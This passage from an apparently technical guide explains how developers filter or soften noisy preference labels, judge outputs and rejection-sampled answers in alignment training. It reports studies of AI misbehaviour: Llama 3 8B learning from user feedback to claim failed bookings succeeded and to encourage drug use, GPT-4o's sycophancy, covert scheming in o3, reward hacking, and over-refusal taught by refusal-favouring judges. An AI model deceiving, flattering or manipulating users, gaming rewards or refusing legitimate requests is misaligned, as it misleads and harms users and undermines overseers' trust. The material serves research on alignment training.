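Preference pairs whose two answers have similar reward scores can be poor training data. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) sampled 200 answers per prompt and built pairs from different parts of the score range. Llama 3 8B reached a length-corrected win rate of 34.6% when trained on pairs whose rejected answer scored nearly as high as the preferred one, compared with 48.2% when trained on well-chosen pairs with a wider gap.

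A filter that keeps only wide gaps can also remove excellent answers. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) shows that DPO doesn't directly train a model to make such answers more likely if none appear in the comparisons. It recommends checking that the filtered data keeps high-scoring answers as well as clear preferences.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports a test of filtering by annotator agreement, using preference pairs from a chat product that were each judged by three people. Training a reward model only on unanimous pairs raised its accuracy by about 4 percentage points on test pairs that were also unanimous. The test left out all contested pairs, so it can't show whether filtering hurt accuracy on them. The developers also found the lower-agreement data useful for training.

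### Correcting the loss instead

A developer can keep every pair and change the loss, the quantity that training tries to minimise. Let L be the usual loss for the recorded label and L′ the loss for the opposite label. Label smoothing treats each label as probably right:

smoothed loss = (1 − ε) · L + ε · L′

This stops the model from becoming too confident. A noise-corrected loss, used in a variant of DPO called rDPO, subtracts the second term instead:

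corrected loss = ((1 − ε) · L − ε · L′) / (1 − 2ε)

If errors are random and ε is right, the corrected loss equals, on average, the loss from clean labels. But the correction magnifies the signal and the noise together. In the worked example, it would leave the ratio for all 10,000 pairs at 50, because it applies one error rate to every pair and doesn't identify which labels are wrong.

The experiments favour dropping suspect pairs. In Gao and colleagues' tests, label smoothing gave win rates of 12.7% and 14.8%, about the same as ordinary DPO, but they set ε at 40%, which is probably too high. Yeh and Li found that rDPO scored lower than ordinary DPO on all four uncleaned datasets. Removing the pairs flagged by the committee improved rDPO on all four, but it still scored below ordinary DPO trained on the uncleaned data, though better settings might narrow that gap.

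Soft methods help more when they use information about each pair. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) trained Llama 3.2 3B on 7,500 pairs, using a loss that sets a larger margin between the preferred and rejected responses when the preference is stronger. When preference strength came from reference scores, the model beat ordinary DPO in 60% of comparisons, compared with 56% when every pair had the same margin.

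Weighting adds little when labels are close to coin flips. If the developer in the worked example gave the 4,000 doubtful pairs the ideal small weight instead of dropping them, the ratio would rise only from 61.97 to 62.05. The case for keeping them depends on whether they cover something the other pairs don't.

### Cautious scoring with several reward models

Even a reward model trained on clean labels will overrate some answers, and reinforcement learning steers the language model towards them. Over-optimisation occurs when the reward model's scores keep rising but the answers get worse. Researchers often measure it with a much larger "gold" reward model in place of human judgement.

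One defence is to train several reward models and trust a high score only when they agree. Suppose three models score one answer 9, 8 and 2, and all score another answer 6. The first answer has the higher average, 6.3 against 6. Taking the lowest score reverses the order, 2 against 6. Subtracting the standard deviation from the average also reverses it, giving 3.2 against 6.

Taking the lowest score is a very strict filter. If each of five models independently overrates 20% of bad answers and underrates 10% of good ones, all five will overrate only 0.03% of the bad answers, but 41% of the good ones will be underrated by at least one model. As in RLVR, these good answers stay in training with a low reward. Unusual good answers are likely to be underrated most often, because reward models disagree most about answers unlike their training data. Subtracting a small multiple of the disagreement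 is milder, and the developer can adjust the multiple.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) was an early study of this approach. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), which reviews such work, reports that cautious scoring can substantially reduce over-optimisation, particularly when the labels are noisy. It also cites a 2022 study in which Gleave and Irving used disagreement among reward models to choose which pairs people should label next. This worked no better than choosing at random.

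The calculation for five models assumed independent errors, and real reward models share many of theirs. If they made exactly the same errors, five models would admit 20% of the bad answers, just as one does. For averages, the variance of the error with m models is

σ² · (ρ + (1 − ρ) / m)

where σ² is the variance for one model and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If ρ is 0.5, five models reduce the variance by 40%, and no number of models can reduce it by more than half.

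Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested how to make reward models' errors less similar. Ensembles of models from separate pretraining runs worked better than ensembles whose models differed only in their fine-tuning, and both beat a single model. Neither eliminated reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing the intended task, because some errors appeared in every model in the ensemble. Adding models can't correct a fault in the labels they all learned from. If annotators tend to prefer longer answers, for example, every model will learn to prefer them.

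### Disagreement that isn't error

The Bradley-Terry formula gives the same result whether annotators err 30% of the time or 30% of people prefer the other answer. Suppose three annotators come from a population with that 30% minority, and a developer keeps only unanimous pairs. All three will choose the majority's answer 34.3% of the time and the minority's 2.7% of the time. The filter keeps 37% of the pairs, and the minority's share of the labels falls from 30% to 7%. This is a good result if the minority labels were mistakes, but if they were real preferences, the filter has removed most of them.

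*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that annotators disagreed about which answer was better on 39% of the 10,000 pairs in MultiPref and 24% of the 12,000 in HelpSteer2, not counting pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference. These include the 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs on which some annotators strongly preferred one answer and others strongly preferred the other. In a sample of 50 disagreements from each dataset, errors in the answers played a part in 14% for MultiPref and 24% for HelpSteer2, while length played a part in 38% and 44%. In a fifth of the MultiPref disagreements, both answers were refusals and people differed over which refusal was better. Filtering out pairs on which annotators disagree would therefore discard some of the evidence about how a model should decline a request.

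Some of this filtering happens before a developer sees the data. Zhang and colleagues note that the original public release of HelpSteer2 leaves out the pairs with high disagreement. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) finds that technical reports often give only partial reasons, or none, for design choices such as how to handle disagreement.

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had people in the United States and Germany rate the toxicity of 1,761 answers, which produced 5,475 ratings. To test the effect on trained models, they used DPO to train seven models on five versions of the ratings and had GPT-4o mini score the toxicity of the models' outputs.

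| Ratings used in training | Reduction in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating | 0.242 |
| Average for each answer | 0.229 |
| Majority vote | 0.158 |
| First rater only | 0.146 |
| Answers with full agreement only | 0.039 |

Requiring full agreement may have done poorly mostly because it left little data, which slowed learning. Raters disagreed on about 85% of the answers, so this version probably contained fewer than 300. Comparing averaging with majority voting is a better test, because both produce one label per answer, yet averaging reduced toxicity by 45% more. An average is a kind of soft label that preserves a minority's objection, which a majority vote discards.

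The choice of raters also matters. Men rated the same answers as 18% less toxic than women did, and models trained on women's ratings produced slightly less toxic text. The difference in the models' toxicity was 0.035, much smaller than the differences between ways of handling disagreement.

Filtering out unreliable annotators can shift the labels too. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for people who gave different ratings to nearly identical prompts. One person rated a request to override a reactor's safety controls 100 out of 100 for harm and a reworded version 0. The less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half. Removing the inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

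Those changes could correct the data or distort it. Some inconsistency is plainly noise, as when one person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. But a careful person may also rate a hard case inconsistently. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators produces a better reward model. A developer who removes them should at least check how the average harm rating changes.

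Keeping every label doesn't fully protect a minority either. *No Preference Left Behind* (2024) found that, as DPO training went on, the model increasingly favoured the majority's preferred answers and ranked the minority's further below the alternatives. A developer who wants to preserve both views needs a model that can represent them, for example by predicting a range of scores for an answer instead of one number.

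### Vetoing feedback from users

Ratings from ordinary users are free and plentiful, but users sometimes reward answers that harm them. One remedy is to have another model remove conversations where this happens before training. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested this with simulated users.

In one study, researchers repeatedly trained Llama 3 8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in four settings. In one setting, users asked for help with a booking, but the tool failed. Users disliked hearing about the error and couldn't see the tool, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another, it learned to encourage drug use and violence among users who wanted encouragement. Even when only 2% of users gave such feedback, the model learned to recognise them and treat them this way, while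 behaving well with everyone else.

The researchers then used GPT-4o mini to veto training conversations. They tried a general question about harm, a written set of principles, a five-point scale with a strict threshold, and training on vetoed conversations as bad examples instead of discarding them. Vetoes often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best. In the booking task, the veto stopped the lies, but the model instead learned to talk users out of booking, for example by questioning their choice of destination.

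Each round of training produced new conversations for the veto to filter, so the data, unlike a fixed dataset, could change in response to the filter. Harmful conversations that the veto missed still received good ratings, so training made them more common. In two of the settings, the model learned harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that the veto had classified as harmless. Measuring the veto's error rate before training would therefore have given too low an estimate.

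Mixing in standard safety data reduced harmful behaviour only slightly, even when it made up as much as 75% of the training data. The models did do better on tests for toxicity and sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them regardless of the facts).

In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later (*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025). The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), OpenAI concluded that this reward had weakened its main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". A filter that judges one conversation at a time can't detect this problem, because the ratings were a useful signal that became harmful through the weight they received.

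Later work suggests that the judge, like the users, may be unreliable. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) studied scoring guides that a language model had written for values such as supportiveness. When a guide described support as validation or deference, reinforcement learning with that guide could make a model sycophantic. A veto model that follows such a guide would let flattery through.

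A veto can also discard good signals that only users can supply. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), a model judge tended to prefer answers revised without the user's feedback, even though the feedback helped resolve the user's problem. A developer can reduce this loss by having the judge veto only clear harm rather than pick the answer it prefers. It also helps to have people audit a sample of both vetoed and accepted conversations after each round of training.

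## Filtering in constitutional training

Constitutional training relies mostly on examples and judgements that models generate. Generated examples are easy to produce, so a developer can discard most of them and still have enough. But the model that writes the examples and the model that judges them often follow the same principles, so if a principle is mistaken, an example that repeats the mistake can get a perfect score.

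### The original method

In 2022, Bai and colleagues started with a model they had trained only to be helpful. They gave it 182,831 prompts meant to draw out harmful answers. The model criticised and rewrote each answer four times, each time using a principle drawn at random from a list of 16. The researchers then fine-tuned a pretrained model on these revisions, about 731,000 in total, and on about 271,000 ordinary helpful answers to preserve helpfulness.

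In the second phase, a judging model compared pairs of answers, again using a randomly chosen principle for each pair. The researchers also added 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness. A developer can reject or soften signals at several points in this process.

| Step | Original method | Possible filter |
|---|---|---|
| Critique | Used every critique, including inaccurate ones | Redo critiques that misdescribe the answer |
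| Revision | Trained on the revisions from every round | Drop revisions that are still harmful or no longer useful |
| Preference label | Used the judging model's probabilities, with limits in one variant | Drop pairs that the judge finds hard to separate |
| Reward | Used the preference model's score | Trust high scores only when several models agree |

Bai and colleagues relied more on rewriting and softening training signals than on rejecting them. The model's critiques of its own answers were often inaccurate or overstated, but its revisions were still generally less harmful than the originals. Each round of revision raised the average harmlessness score and lowered the average helpfulness score. A filter that kept only the most harmless revision would therefore tend to select less helpful answers.

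*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that constitutional training makes models less helpful and that the extra synthetic data can cause small models to collapse, as happened with Llama 3 8B.

### Softening labels instead of discarding them

Bai and colleagues labelled each pair of answers with the probabilities that the judging model assigned to them. If it assigned 70% to answer A, they trained the preference model towards 70% for that answer. These soft labels worked much better than hard labels of 0% or 100%, probably because the judging model was fairly well calibrated.

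A soft label keeps a doubtful pair in training but limits its influence. Early in training, when the preference model scores both answers about equally, a label that gives A a probability of q pulls the model towards A with a strength of 2q − 1, compared with 1 for a hard label. A 70% label has a strength of 0.4, and a 50% label has no effect. If a developer instead dropped every pair below 80% and gave the rest hard labels, a 70% pair would have no influence, and an 81% pair would have as much as a 100% pair.

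In another variant, the judging model wrote out its reasoning (chain of thought) before choosing. The reasoning usually committed it to one answer, so its probabilities were close to 0% or 100% and poorly calibrated. Bai and colleagues therefore clamped them, replacing any probability outside a set range with the nearest limit. A range of 20% to 80% helped slightly, and 40% to 60% helped more. Without clamping, the trained models gave more extreme responses.

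Clamping doesn't separate right labels from wrong ones. At 60%, both have a fifth of their full strength, so the ratio between them stays the same. The benefit probably comes from limiting how far apart the scores can move. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the preference model matches a label of q when answer A leads by

ln(q / (1 − q))

Training stops pushing the scores apart at a lead of 4.6 for a 99% label, 1.4 for 80% and 0.4 for 60%. With a 100% label, it never stops. Smaller gaps leave the language model less to gain from exaggerating whatever the judge liked.

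For labels this confident, clamping at 60% is the same as label smoothing with an assumed error rate of 40%. That setting brought almost no benefit in the DPO experiments described earlier. Bai and colleagues judged the improvement qualitatively, so the evidence for these exact limits is weak.

### Judges that read the specification

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company taught its o-series reasoning models to consult a written safety specification. In Constitutional AI, the principles only helped to produce the training data. In deliberative alignment, the model also learns the content of the specification, in four steps:

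1. A model receives a prompt with the relevant part of the specification, and writes its reasoning and an answer.
2. A judge model that also sees the specification scores the result, and OpenAI filters the examples by these scores.
3. OpenAI removes the specification from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the surviving examples.
4. The same judge provides rewards for reinforcement learning.

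OpenAI's account doesn't specify whether the judge scored each example several times or whether only the lowest score counted. Taking the lowest score would make the filter stricter but lose more good examples, as it does when the scores come from several reward models. It also wouldn't help if the judge misread a rule the same way every time.

The examples that pass this filter can determine most of what the model learns. In *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models*, OpenAI applied deliberative alignment to o3 and o4-mini with a specification against scheming. Covert actions, defined as deliberately withholding or distorting task-relevant information, became about 30 times less common. According to a reply in the online discussion of *Stress testing deliberative alignment for anti-scheming*, almost all of the drop in sabotage came from the fine-tuning stage, and reinforcement learning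 removed the last few per cent.

#### A filter that kept 6%

An open dataset shows more clearly how much such a filter discards. For *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) collected 40,961 distinct harmful requests and used GPT-4o to sort them into eight categories, each with its own safety policy. DeepSeek-R1 then reasoned about each request under its policy and answered it. GPT-4o scored the results for safety, use of the relevant rules and sound reasoning. Only 2,368 examples, or 5.8%, scored 10 out of 10 on all three.

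The researchers then removed examples from over-represented sources and categories until 1,000 were left. They fine-tuned reasoning models on this set, on 1,000 examples with lower scores, and on SafeChain, an earlier safety dataset. The table gives the average share of safe responses on four tests.

| Training data | 1.5-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| No added safety data | 35.8% | 45.4% |
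| SafeChain, 40,000 examples | 71.3% | 70.6% |
| STAR-1, 1,000 medium-scoring examples | 76.0% | 83.9% |
| STAR-1, 1,000 high-scoring examples | 90.3% | 93.3% |

Training on 1,000 high-scoring examples was clearly better than training on 1,000 medium-scoring ones. Because the sets were the same size, the comparison doesn't measure what the models lost when the researchers discarded the rest. The four tests measure only whether responses are safe, so a model that refused everything would do very well on them.

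#### Filters for advice, stories and character

A developer can also use a judge to remove refusals. The filter for the advice data in *Constitutional adapters* rejected any response that the scorer flagged as a refusal. It also required scores of at least 9 out of 10 for alignment with the reference document and 8 out of 10 for realism. The researchers set these thresholds after reading a pilot sample themselves, which let them check the scorer before using it on the full dataset.

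Other methods label examples by how they were made. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) wrote roughly ten first-person statements for each of 11 characters, such as a humorous or a loving assistant. A teacher model answered prompts with these statements in its instructions, and the model in training answered the same prompts without them. The teacher's answer always counted as the preferred one. This method discards no pairs, but if the teacher gives the worse answer, the pair enters training with the wrong label.

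### When the judge repeats the generator's mistake

Maiya and colleagues used the same model, GLM 4.5 Air, as the teacher and as the judge of which traits the trained models expressed. If it misinterpreted a trait, it could teach the wrong behaviour and then classify that behaviour as correct.

STAR-1 used models from different companies to write and judge answers, but both models could still rely on the same error. GPT-4o chose the category for each request, which determined the policy that DeepSeek-R1 followed when answering and that GPT-4o used to judge the answer. If GPT-4o chose the wrong category, an answer that followed the wrong policy could still score 10.

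A second judge helps only to the extent that its errors differ from the first's. Suppose a developer has 10,000 examples, 1,000 of them bad, and keeps only those that pass every judge. Each judge admits 20% of the bad examples and rejects 10% of the good ones.

| Judges | Bad examples admitted | Good examples lost | Bad share of accepted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 200 | 900 | 2.4% |
| Two, with independent errors | 40 | 1,710 | 0.5% |
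| Two, with a correlation of 0.5 between their errors | 120 | 1,305 | 1.5% |
| Two, with identical errors | 200 | 900 | 2.4% |

If the two judges' errors are independent, adding the second judge keeps out another 160 bad examples but loses another 810 good ones. This is worthwhile if admitting a bad example does more than about five times as much harm as losing a good one. If the judges make identical errors, adding the second changes nothing.

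Adding a second judge can also make the filter worse. If both judges admit the same bad examples but make independent mistakes on good ones, the second judge removes 810 more good examples and no more bad ones. The judges' overall agreement rate won't reveal this problem, so the developer needs a set of examples that people have labelled as bad to measure how often both judges admit the same ones.

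*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) recommends using judges from different vendors, because models from the same family share biases. It uses the judges' disagreements to find ambiguous principles. A person then decides how to resolve each problem, and a model revises the text and checks it for conflicts. This works well for finding unclear rules but is less useful against a rule that is clear but wrong, since competent judges from every vendor may apply it in the same way.

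A stricter threshold doesn't help with such a rule either. Suppose the principles forbid all help with cyberattacks. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an instructor who wants students to attack a simple website that the class hosts itself. A generator that follows the rule refuses, and a judge that follows it gives the refusal full marks. Raising the pass mark from 8 to 10 keeps the refusal and removes more of the answers that tried to account for the classroom setting.

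### How a filter can teach refusal

Over-refusal, or refusing harmless requests, is the main distortion to look for in this kind of training. A judge can easily approve a short refusal because it contains nothing dangerous, while a helpful answer to a borderline request contains much more that the judge could object to.

Suppose a developer generates 1,000 answers to borderline but legitimate requests, half of them helpful and half of them refusals. The judge gives 90% of each kind at least 8 out of 10, but it gives a perfect 10 to 80% of the refusals and only 20% of the helpful answers. A pass mark of 8 keeps 450 of each kind, while a pass mark of 10 keeps 400 refusals and 100 helpful answers, so 80% of the remaining data teaches the model to refuse.

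Human judges can cause the same distortion. In earlier work, Bai and colleagues asked crowdworkers to choose the more harmless response, which probably produced a lot of data that favoured evasive answers. Models trained on those labels often gave stock refusals on sensitive subjects. The constitutional models were almost never evasive, but too much reinforcement learning made them harsh or led them to add stock reassurances to most replies to hostile prompts. Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help.

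Filtering is only one cause of over-refusal. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) points out that models can reject harmless requests even when every safety label in their training data is correct. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) offers an explanation, finding that models were more likely to refuse harmless requests close in meaning to cues they had learned to associate with refusal. Removing wrong labels wouldn't break that association, because the cues also appear in correctly labelled harmful requests.

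Safety tests can miss damage to a model's helpfulness. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, Deepthought-8B, on 500 harmful requests in several ways. Before this training, one attack that misrepresents harmful requests succeeded 48.7% of the time. Training the model to give a stock refusal reduced this to 6.1%, while training it to reason from example cases reduced it only to 31.1%. A developer who looked only at these results would choose the stock refusals, but they made the model refuse harmless requests indiscriminately. Reasoning from cases preserved much more of its helpfulness.

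XSTest and OR-Bench, two common tests for over-refusal, contain harmless prompts with alarming language. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) measures over-refusal and harmful compliance together, because a model can improve on either one just by changing how often it refuses. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) reports that over-refusal has risen with safety in most models, but that the trade-off isn't inevitable. Its training method increased over-refusal slightly in Gemma 2 2B and left it unchanged or slightly lower in the other models tested.

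### Remedies for over-refusal

#### Paired borderline prompts

STAR-1 contained only harmful requests, and the models trained on it showed signs of refusing harmless ones too. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the 1,000 requests as harmless ones with a similar structure. DeepSeek-R1 answered them, and 915 answers passed a check for suiting a harmless request. Adding these examples raised the share of XSTest prompts that the models answered properly from 68.9% to 78.1%, averaged over two models. The share of safe responses on the safety tests fell from 94.0% to 90.3%.

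The models therefore gained 9.2 percentage points on one measure and lost 3.7 on the other. If a product received equal numbers of the two kinds of request, the change would be worthwhile unless an unsafe response was more than about 2.5 times as harmful as a wrongful refusal. Most developers would put the ratio far higher for serious hazards, but they might not for requests about rude jokes.

The harmless examples should resemble the harmful ones. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* substantially reduced over-refusal by matching harmless training prompts to the cues that led models to refuse, instead of using general harmless data. The models kept a strong defence against attacks.

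#### Graded rules and example cases

OpenAI's rule-based rewards can reward a refusal for being right while penalising its tone, which a judge that only accepts or rejects an answer can't do. As The Decoder's *Rule-based rewards* explains, the rules require a firm refusal when a user asks for instructions to commit violence, an empathetic refusal when a request concerns self-harm, and compliance with harmless requests. A grading model scores each response against these rules. OpenAI combines the scores in a simple formula, using weights learned from a small set of examples, and adds the result to a separate reward for helpfulness.

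More detailed rules can also make models refuse too much. Jin and colleagues found that giving models a long list of safety rules with each request made all three models they tested less helpful on harmless requests. The rules may have drawn the models' attention to alarming words, such as "eliminate" in a question about eliminating jobs at a company. A short instruction with example cases protected better against harmful requests than the long list. Their final method, CADA, uses such cases in reinforcement learning without a data filter. It reduced over-refusal on XSTest even though its training focused on requests that the model should refuse.

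#### Safe partial answers

Refusal training treats a request as either safe or unsafe, so it has no place for an answer that helps in general terms but leaves out dangerous details. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the alternative that OpenAI used for GPT-5. A judge with access to the specification still removes unsafe examples before fine-tuning. But the examples now include full answers, partial answers and refusals that suggest a safe alternative. In reinforcement learning, the reward is

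reward = helpfulness × safety

where both scores run from 0 to 1. A severe violation has a safety score of 0 and earns nothing, however helpful it is. Minor violations lose only part of the reward.

This softens the effect of an overcautious judge. Suppose a complete answer to a harmless question deserves 1 for both helpfulness and safety, but the judge gives it only 0.5 for safety. The answer earns 0.5, still more than a flat refusal that scores 1 for safety and 0.1 for helpfulness. If the developer instead gave no reward to any answer with a safety score below 0.8, the refusal would earn more. But a dangerous answer that the judge wrongly scores at 0.5 for safety would also earn more than the refusal without that cutoff.

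OpenAI compared this method with refusal training on two otherwise matched models. On about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, the new method made responses safer when the user's intent was unclear, and about equally safe when the intent was clearly harmless or malicious. Among safe responses to malicious prompts, helpfulness rose by more than 1 point on a 4-point scale, largely because the model offered cautions and alternatives instead of a flat refusal. Safety fell slightly on malicious requests for help with illegal acts, but Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures were probably less severe.

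The automatic grader used OpenAI's policies to judge safety, so mistakes in the policies could have affected its judgments. Yuan and colleagues therefore also had people compare the two models' responses to 2,000 prompts about illegal behaviour, without showing them the policies. The raters judged 90% of the new model's responses safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the new model's response more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's more helpful in 30%.

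## Rejection sampling: training on the outputs that pass a check

In mathematics and programming, an automatic check can test each answer, so a developer doesn't have to rely on a judge's opinion. Rejection sampling keeps the attempts that pass and fine-tunes a model on them, either the one that produced the attempts or a different one.

In rejection sampling, a strict filter helps only if it removes a larger share of the wrong answers than of the right ones. Rejection sampling seems well suited to strict filtering because replacing a lost good attempt takes only a little computing time. However, some unwanted behaviour can get through even when every accepted answer is right.

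### The share of accepted answers that are right

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p. The check accepts a right answer with probability t and a wrong one with probability f. A single attempt is then both right and accepted with probability p · t, and both wrong and accepted with probability (1 − p) · f. The share of accepted answers that are right is therefore

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

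The table compares a lenient check (t = 90%, f = 5%) with a strict one (t = 45%, f = 1%).

| Model's success rate | Check | Accepted answers that are right | Attempts per accepted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Lenient | 67% | 7 |
| 10% | Strict | 83% | 19 |
| 1% | Lenient | 15% | 17 |
| 1% | Strict | 31% | 69 |

The strict check loses more than half of the right answers but still produces cleaner data. The reason is easier to see in terms of odds:

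right-to-wrong ratio among accepted answers = p / (1 − p) × t / f

The lenient check has a t/f of 18 and the strict one has a t/f of 45. If the strict check had reduced f only to 2.5%, its t/f would also be 18, and the developer would need twice as many attempts to get the same amount of data at the same quality.

Hard problems need much stricter checks. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, a check with t = 45% would need an f of about 0.09% to bring the share of accepted answers that are right back up to 83%. Without such a check, it may be better to leave the problem out. If admitting a wrong answer does k times as much harm as losing a right one, the accepted answers do more good than harm only when their ratio of right to wrong exceeds k. With the strict check, that ratio is 5 at a success rate of 10% and only 0.45 at 1%.

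An audit of the whole dataset can easily miss this. Suppose a developer has 1,000 easy problems that the model solves 90% of the time and 1,000 hard ones that it solves 1% of the time, and samples ten attempts at each. The lenient check accepts 8,100 right and 50 wrong answers to the easy problems, and 90 right and 495 wrong answers to the hard ones. Overall, 94% of the accepted answers are right, but 85% of the accepted answers to hard problems are wrong. A developer should therefore group problems by the model's success rate and audit the accepted answers in each group separately.

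### What more attempts can and can't fix

By generating more answers, a developer can replace any number of right answers that the check rejects, as long as it accepts some right answers. But the number of wrong answers that pass grows in the same proportion. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied this problem in systems that keep trying until an answer passes and then submit it. They had models solve the HumanEval programming problems, checked the solutions with the standard tests, and then used a much larger set of tests to find which accepted solutions were wrong. One solution was supposed to pick out the positive numbers in a list but also turned decimals into integers. It passed because the standard tests contained only integers.

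The researchers gave each right solution a value of 1 and each wrong one a penalty, with no penalty for the attempts themselves. When the penalty was 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models. Models tended to solve easy problems within a few attempts, so the solutions accepted later came mostly from hard problems and were more often wrong. The decline was much more gradual for some models, such as Code Llama.

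A developer building a dataset faces the same decision about when to give up on a problem. Stroebl and colleagues suggest that weak models with imperfect checks can't produce data good enough to train competitive reasoning models, but they didn't train any models to test this. A subset of tasks with poor tests also caused much of the trouble, so repairing or dropping those tasks may help more than tightening the check everywhere.

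Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives a formula for how strictness and the number of attempts interact. If the system makes N attempts and submits one accepted answer at random, the chance that it submits a right answer is

share of accepted answers that are right × (1 − (1 − A)^N)

where A is the overall acceptance rate, pt + (1 − p)f. The second factor is the chance that the check accepts anything at all. For the two checks above and a problem that the model solves 10% of the time, the formula gives these results:

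| Attempts | Lenient check | Strict check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 5% |
| 4 | 29% | 17% |
| 16 | 60% | 49% |
| 64 | 67% | 81% |

The lenient check does better with few attempts, but the strict one overtakes it as the number grows. Iyengar found the same pattern with a coding agent on SWE-bench Verified, where a model estimated whether each code change was right. With one attempt per task, rejecting changes rated below 0.5 reduced the share of tasks solved from 32.5% to 25.1%. The best policy was no check for one attempt, a lenient check for two and a stricter one for four or more.

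This result probably overstates the case for leniency in training. The experiment counted a wrong answer and no answer equally as failures, but a wrong training example can do more harm than a missing one. The result does apply to coverage, though, because a strict check will remove many problems from the dataset if a developer makes only one or two attempts at each.

#### Asking more judges

Where no answer key or test suite exists, a developer may use several model judges and accept an answer when most of them approve. This improves the data only if it raises t/f. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, Iyengar found that replacing one call to a randomly chosen judge with a majority vote of nine calls raised the acceptance rate from 93.1% to 95.5% for right answers and from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong ones, so t/f fell slightly. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six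 of the eight available judges. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the nine-call vote reduced the acceptance rate for wrong answers by a quarter and raised the rate for right ones by 7%.

#### Stronger models write more convincing mistakes

The value of f also depends on which model wrote the answers. On HumanEval, Iyengar found that the standard tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong solutions from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, but 31% of those from GPT-4o. Across 17 models, the rate correlated almost perfectly with ability. A strong model's mistakes are probably subtler, so a short list of tests catches fewer of them.

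Iyengar presents this as a replication of the 2024 study, which seems to have found the opposite, that weaker models produce more false positives. The two findings can both be true because the papers measure different things. Stroebl and colleagues report the share of accepted solutions that are wrong, while Iyengar reports f, the share of wrong solutions that the tests accept. Suppose the tests accept every right solution. If a weak model is right 10% of the time and f = 1.5%, 12% of its accepted solutions are wrong. If a strong model is right 90% of the time and f = 31%, only 3% of its accepted solutions are wrong, because it makes so few mistakes.

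Developers often repeat rejection sampling in rounds, using the improved model to write the next attempts. They should measure f again in each round, because the old value will probably be too low. If the check produces a score, adjusting the threshold may be enough to offset the increase. At a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 reward models accepted more wrong answers from a 70-billion-parameter model than from an 8-billion-parameter one. When Iyengar reset the thresholds so that 90% of each model's right answers passed, only 9 of the 19 still accepted more wrong answers from the larger model. A test suite that returns only pass or fail has no threshold to adjust, so the developer has to write better tests.

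### The hard problems that drop out

Making the same number of attempts at every problem also biases the dataset towards easy ones. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *DART-Math*, measured this in part of MetaMathQA, a widely used training set whose creators had sampled solutions to the MATH competition problems and discarded the wrong ones. The dataset had no new solutions for 51.1% of the problems at the highest difficulty level. That level had the most problems in the original set but only 10.5% of the accepted solutions.

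To fix this, they kept sampling until each problem had enough right answers. One version aimed for 40 per problem. Another set the number in proportion to the model's failure rate, up to 192 for the hardest problems, and included at least one solution to every easy problem. Both limited the number of attempts. They compared the resulting datasets with one built by ordinary rejection sampling, each with about 590,000 examples. The table gives the average accuracy on six mathematics tests.

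| Model trained | Same number of attempts | Same number of right answers | More right answers for harder problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 34.3% | 37.4% | 38.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35.2% | 38.7% | 39.7% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 48.3% | 49.2% | 49.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 48.5% | 49.1% | 49.3% |

The datasets were the same size, so the improvement came from changing the mix, which is good evidence of distortion. The gains were much smaller for DeepSeekMath 7B and Llama 3 70B. Tong and colleagues think these models had already learned, during pretraining, most of what they could learn from the problems.

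When the dataset was small, making sure each easy problem had an answer raised accuracy on a simpler test by about 8 percentage points. But adding one right answer for each missing hard problem did little for accuracy on MATH. Losing the last few examples of a hard skill may therefore matter less than never having had enough of them.

For this repair, Tong and colleagues generated about 150 million attempts, which took 160 days of computing on one A100 graphics processor. Most of the work went into the last few problems. The version that aimed for 40 right answers per problem reached that target on 90% of the problems after about 5 million attempts. Using a second model to fill the gaps may not help much, since models tend to fail on the same problems. Iyengar found that Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B each solved the same 38 of 128 MATH problems less than 5% of the time.

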